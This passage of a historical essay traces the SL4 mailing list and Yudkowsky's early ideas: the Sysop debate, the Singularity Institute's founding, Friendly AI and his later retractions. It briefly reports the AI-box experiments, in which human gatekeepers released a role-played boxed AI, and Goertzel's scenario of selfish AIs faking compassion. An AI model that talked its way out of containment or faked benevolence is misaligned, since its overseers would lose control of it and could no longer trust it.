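The lower limit does not follow. Suppose each of these problems independently has a 70% chance of occurring. The chance of avoiding both is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, or 9%, even though neither problem is 90% likely on its own. Programming errors would reduce that chance further.

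Den Otter nevertheless accepted the range as "reasonable enough", if somewhat optimistic, and claimed the same odds for uploading. He expected rational superhuman minds to deter one another, as nuclear powers do, rather than fight until only one remained. On 26 March Yudkowsky gave such a standoff a 20% to 40% chance of being physically stable, but objected that the uploaders could never reach it because one of them would pull ahead first. By this point the argument was about whether several people could improve their minds at the same pace, and neither man had evidence on that.

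### Should selfish and altruistic people choose alike?

Yudkowsky said that building the Sysop was right under selfishness, altruism and "Externalism", by which he apparently meant serving whatever objective purpose the universe might have. With his own two figures, the selfish person and the altruist both choose the Sysop. But if the Sysop had a 30% chance of working and each of a thousand uploaders had a 40% chance of surviving, a selfish member of the group should upload. An altruist would still build the Sysop, because 30% of six billion people is 1.8 billion expected survivors, compared with 400 from uploading, unless the uploaders would go on to protect everyone else.

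The selfish case also depends on how much a person values extra resources. Yudkowsky estimated a 10% to 70% chance that a Sysop would give each human 10^47 particles to compute with, and at most a 0.1% chance that an uploader would win and have 10^56. At 0.1%, the uploader would get 10^53 particles on average, over a million times more than the Sysop offers. Rejecting that gamble makes sense only if people get little extra enjoyment from extra resources. Yudkowsky thought it obvious that they do, and den Otter said that he too would take a guaranteed six-billionth of the solar system over a one-in-six-billion chance of having it all.

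They also disagreed about timing. Den Otter was willing to let the research continue but wanted to delay the final steps until uploading had clearly failed, at which point he would support a temporary Sysop. Yudkowsky pointed to the 150,000 people who die every day and argued that an altruist has to weigh all of those deaths against waiting, while a selfish person considers only the risk to himself.

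Yudkowsky and den Otter disagreed most sharply over objective morality. Yudkowsky wrote that if an objective mind decided that he and den Otter needed killing, and they too were superhuman minds, they would agree and commit suicide. Den Otter would accept objective goals only if they did not conflict with his own enlightened interest. Yudkowsky admitted that the two were "fundamentally and mortally opposed" on this point, and said it was fortunate that neither had any influence on the outcome.

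Yudkowsky had considered a design in which a seed AI would pause before it could discover an objective morality, upload humanity, give people thousands of subjective millennia to enjoy themselves, and then continue. Den Otter thought this sounded good. Yudkowsky doubted that the AI would stop, because improving itself a little further would always look like the way to find out whether it should stop.

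When den Otter asked for the logic behind altruism, Yudkowsky called it "inertia", unless objective morality turned out to support it. He would give it up for an objective purpose. His altruism played the same role in his thinking as human wishes did in the AI he was planning.

### Words for a benevolent AI

In these messages from February and March 2000, Yudkowsky wrote about default motivations, suggestions, momentum and flaw tolerance, and he used the word "nice" when he described how an AI might turn out well. The word "Friendly" does not appear in any of the messages.

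The new term "Friendly AI" appeared in the autumn. On 29 September, Emlyn, an Extropians subscriber, posted in a thread called "Why would AI want to be friendly?", with a small "f". In October, Yudkowsky told the same list that he and the AI researcher Ben Goertzel had exchanged comments about "Friendly AI" on SL4, and that a section on it for *Coding a Transhuman AI* was still unpublished. The following June, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) treated the subject at book length and used "Friendly" to mean benevolent.

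## What became of the list and of its early assumptions

Yudkowsky announced version 2.0a of *Coding a Transhuman AI* to the Extropians on 18 May 2000, declaring that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived". He had hurried to finish it before a Foresight Institute gathering. He wrote on the institute's news site that the paper covered building a general intelligence and the special problems of a seed AI.

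This paper predates SL4. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, a chronology that Issa Rice began, dates the first version to 1998.

### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Stoeckel, who later took the name Atkins, incorporated the Singularity Institute in Georgia on 27 July 2000. The Institute's website gives that date, but *Yudkowsky* (2005), a blog's copy of the Wikipedia article on the Institute, gives 22 July. According to the same article, Yudkowsky and Brian Atkins, an internet entrepreneur, had met on the Extropians list.

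The plan for an institute was also older than SL4. When Yudkowsky posted *The Plan to Singularity* to the Extropians in January 2000, its table of contents already listed a section on "Institute initiation". SL4 may have helped the founders stay in touch that spring, but no message shows that it did.

The founding changed Yudkowsky's strategy. On 1 September he marked large parts of the *Plan* obsolete, explaining in a note at the top that it might no longer be necessary to start a whole AI industry, and that the Institute did not currently plan to develop its AI as open source. SL4 members still discussed the open-source approach, since Arctic Fox listed an open-source seed AI among the recent topics in April 2001.

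The Institute, which has called itself MIRI since 2013, now says its original goal was to accelerate progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its tax return for 2000 gives the mission as "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". The two descriptions are compatible, because the founders could have wanted to create a benevolent AI soon.

### Goertzel on SL4

SL4 had left Onelist by 1 October 2000. Ben Goertzel, who was developing an AI system called Webmind, wrote to the list that evening at sl4@sysopmind.com. His message survives because Brian Atkins forwarded it to the Extropians the next day.

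Somebody on SL4 had asked Goertzel whether he worried about runaway AI, or about what people might do with an AI they could control. He was more worried about evil humans, and had no "big" concerns about an AI turning evil by itself. He argued that AI programs would have no inbuilt urge for aggression, because they would not grow up among predators and prey and would succeed by being useful to people.

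He attached a long excerpt from his forthcoming book, *Creating Internet Intelligence*, and the excerpt makes his answer look less secure. In it he imagines a society of Webminds that programmers could make compassionate by having each one's happiness rise when the others are happy. But a single selfish Webmind would have an advantage, its success would encourage people to introduce more, and the compassion would disappear.

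Goertzel considered two remedies. He rejected the first, a global authority that admitted only compassionate Webminds, because nobody owns the Internet. The second was for Webminds to refuse to deal with selfish ones, even at a short-term loss. They would have to judge selfishness from outward signs, but selfish Webminds would learn to fake compassion, and compassionate ones might seem selfish by accident. Competition could therefore reward bad behaviour even without predators. Goertzel still expected a good outcome, partly because Webminds could change much faster than humans, but he called this an intuition.

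In the message, Atkins was answering Eugene Leitl, an Extropian who had asked the Institute to reconsider whether it would end up with the AI it intended to build, especially if it used evolutionary algorithms. Atkins replied that the Institute had no plans to use them and that Leitl had more to fear from others, such as Goertzel.

### Moderation and a new address

SL4 had its own domain by October 2002, when Bill Hibbard, who was not a subscriber, sent a message to the list at sl4@sl4.org. According to a 2004 page about the SL4 chat room, sl4.org shared a computer with the Extropy Institute and several other organisations, and there was "considerable overlap" between the people in their chat rooms, so the break with the Extropians was evidently more about subject and rules than about people.

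In February 2002, Yudkowsky called SL4 a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" one, but he had not decided whether its new chat room also needed moderation. By 2004 the chat room was much less formal than the list and, unlike the list, "sometimes newbie-friendly".

The Singularity Institute used SL4 to reach supporters. In an update of 30 April 2003, Yudkowsky told list members that the Institute needed an executive director and "extremely bright programmers", and that he hoped to attract the programmers with a book on rationality. The book idea presumably led to the blog posts from which he started LessWrong in 2009. In May 2004 the Institute asked in its newsletter for donors to match a $10,000 grant.

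The "AI-box" experiments have a closer connection with the list. Yudkowsky ran them to test the idea of keeping an AI in sealed hardware, with one communications channel to its programmers, until they are sure it is safe. He played the AI, and somebody else played the gatekeeper, who could let it out. Timelines cites SL4 threads for three such experiments, with Nathan Russell in March 2002, David McFadzean in July 2002 and Carl Shulman in August 2005. All three gatekeepers released the AI. Justin Corwin, another member, ran his own experiments and reported on them to SL4, with a partial transcript.

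### The proposal to close SL4

On 13 March 2011 a subscriber suggested formally closing the list, which he considered long defunct. The few who replied were divided. He then sent figures comparing SL4 with the Extropians' current list, LessWrong, the blog Overcoming Bias and Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction. LessWrong was roughly a thousand times as active as SL4. He waited a month for further discussion, then unsubscribed, reporting that he had seen only spam since.

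*Online Community Aging*, a blog post from October 2011, graphs the monthly messages on SL4 and three other declining mailing lists. All four had much less discussion than before, but still some, so calling SL4 "defunct" was slightly too strong. The post explains that people stay subscribed and can still respond to something interesting, but mostly post their own best material elsewhere. It is unclear whether anyone ever formally closed SL4.

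Former readers fondly remembered Wei Dai's exchanges with Yudkowsky, Corwin's experiments, and Rolf Nelson's idea about deterrence, which he first posted on the list. The subscriber who wanted to close the list complained about repetition, too little moderation and one member's persistent misunderstandings of basic computer science, even though the list was moderated and Yudkowsky had meant to keep it off the basics. Another reader had been willing to subscribe but expected that many potential readers would not, and so commented on Overcoming Bias instead.

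Nobody wanted to lose the archive. The man who proposed closing the list expected sl4.org to disappear by 2030 at the latest, because somebody would have to keep paying at least $8 a year for the domain name. The Internet Archive had a copy up to February 2009, and in May 2011 a reader shared a newer copy of the whole site. Another reader, apparently Wei Dai, wanted the original emails to load into Google Groups. He had asked Yudkowsky for them a few years earlier but got no answer.

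Wei Dai's own collection began only in 2002, the year of his first SL4 post according to Timelines' *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*. The messages from 2000 in the mirror he now hosts must therefore have come from somebody else.

The original site stayed online for at least ten years after the debate. In *SL4 in more legible format*, Ngo (2021) offered to pay for a more readable copy, preferably in a single file. One respondent downloaded every message from sl4.org and combined them into a 128-megabyte file, which crashed Firefox.

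### What replaced objective morality

In February 2000 Yudkowsky hoped that an AI could find the right goals in reality itself. By September he was working on a different answer, and he interrupted *Coding a Transhuman AI* to write a short supplement on "Friendly AI". He sent the result to the Extropians on 18 April 2001, by which time it was more than twice as long as the rest of the paper (Yudkowsky, 2001, *"Friendly AI" appears at last!*). Version 1.0 of *Creating Friendly AI* followed in June.

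Yudkowsky defined Friendly AI as producing actions that benefit humans and do not harm them, in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition concerns behaviour, so a Friendly AI need not copy the human instinct for friendship. Because the definition also covers AIs far more intelligent than humans, he ruled out safeguards that work only while the AI has limited intelligence or believes something false.

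The book describes a planet where two political factions fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents. Suppose a programmer from the left-hand faction tells a traffic-control AI to send cars to the left, although the right is safer. If the AI treats this instruction as its final goal, it will cause accidents. Yudkowsky wanted an AI that would consider why the programmer gave the instruction. Here, the programmer wanted to prevent accidents but was mistaken about how to do it. The AI should keep the goal of preventing accidents, correct the mistake and send the cars to the right.

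His rule for this was "Effects cannot have greater validity than their causes." If a programmer lies to the AI, whatever the AI concluded from the lie loses its support. If radiation flips a bit in its memory and changes a goal, the AI has no reason to think the new goal means anything.

The rule has no stopping point. Tracing causes back far enough leads to a time before life, when there were no valid causes, so nothing later can be valid either. An objective morality would solve this problem. Yudkowsky used the term to mean moral statements that are provably true without relying on earlier moral statements. He wrote that for a year or two, the possibility that such statements exist had been his only basis for preferring one action to another.

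A mere possibility could have that much influence on someone who thought that nothing mattered without objective morality. If they gave it a 10% chance of existing, only that possibility would affect their decisions, because they would have no reason to do one thing rather than another if it didn't exist. In 2001 Yudkowsky accepted that human goals could be valid even without an objective morality, arguing that a rule which invalidates everything also invalidates itself. He had also realised that an objective morality, if there was one, might still need some starting content, and after that he could consider the possibility that no objective morality existed.

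An AI built on the new plan would take its purpose from humans and use the principles it had learned from them to correct flaws in itself, including mistakes its programmers had made. Yudkowsky still welcomed objective morality "if I can get it", but the design no longer depended on it.

He also had to say which humans the AI should learn from. He divided a person into three layers: the mental machinery that nearly all humans share, the abilities and strengths of emotion that vary along a bell curve, and the individual's own beliefs and personality. The AI should ultimately base its principles on the first two and leave out the programmer's personality. It could overlay everyone's versions of a preference in the shared layer and look for the centre.

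Averaging works if people's preferences have a clear centre, as Yudkowsky expected them to. But if half of humanity wants 0 of something and the other half wants 10, the average is 5, which nobody wants. He would presumably have assigned such a split to the personality layer, but then the shared layer may leave many disputes undecided. He called his conclusion about the design "very tentative".

The mailing lists contributed to the book. Yudkowsky took its frequently asked questions from what people had asked on the lists "over the years", and he and Goertzel had discussed Friendly AI on SL4 in the autumn of 2000. He did not say which questions came from SL4 and which from the Extropians list, so SL4's share is unknown.

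### The retraction of December 2004

On 29 December 2004 Yudkowsky replied on SL4 to an essay by Corwin on how to explain the economic value of AI to investors. He warned that people's thinking drifts towards whatever questions others keep asking them. He used his own past as an example, writing that he had been mistaken about the "inevitable benevolence of SIs" (superintelligences).

He thought he would have made the mistake even if the Extropians had not pressed him on the subject, so he did not blame them. He in effect blamed his parents and "a number of other annoying people" for repeating that intelligence has nothing to do with morality, benevolence or emotional maturity. He thought this was false of humans, and defending the connection in humans had prepared him to assume it in AIs too.

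This recollection of his youth cannot be checked. It is consistent with the 2001 account, because his upbringing could explain why the idea attracted him, and the problem of validity could explain how he came to argue for it. But "inevitable" is stronger than what he wrote in March 2000, when he called an AI's motivations a coinflip. Either he had been more confident before then, or he later remembered his old view as simpler than it was.

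Yudkowsky abandoned another early assumption in the same message. Corwin had written that an intelligence beyond the human level would be an absolute departure from human prediction. Yudkowsky replied that he used to say the same, when intelligence was "a sacred mystery" to him. Unpredictability had been central to the strict sense of "Singularity" that he defended in *Dr. Dobb's Journal* in March 2000. He now thought he should start a Friendly AI only if he could make a strong prediction about its effects, even an abstract one. He had also stopped believing that he could build one by trying out promising algorithms. He thought he would have to understand why every part worked, which made Friendly AI harder to build than AI.

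Yudkowsky kept the idea of the seed AI. His main complaint about Corwin's essay was that it left out self-improvement. Corwin expected a period in which companies could sell gradually better AI. Yudkowsky answered that there would be no such period if an AI below the human level became able to improve itself and then rapidly surpassed that level. In his view, somebody had to build a Friendly AI before anyone else built a self-improving one without that protection.

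His technical plans from those years fared worse. In July 2001 the Institute began work on Flare, a programming language for seed AI, and it officially cancelled the project in 2003. According to *Yudkowsky*, it did so because inventing a language for the purpose only showed ignorance of the theory. Yudkowsky had also announced *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence*, a 2002 book chapter, on SL4, but he later wrote that he no longer considered its theory useful.

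According to MIRI, Yudkowsky realised between 2000 and 2003 that aligning smarter-than-human AI with human values would be a problem. SL4 was active throughout those years, but MIRI does not mention the list in its history. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, by then MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book whose title is its conclusion. MIRI now wants all AI development to stop until somebody has solved the alignment problem.
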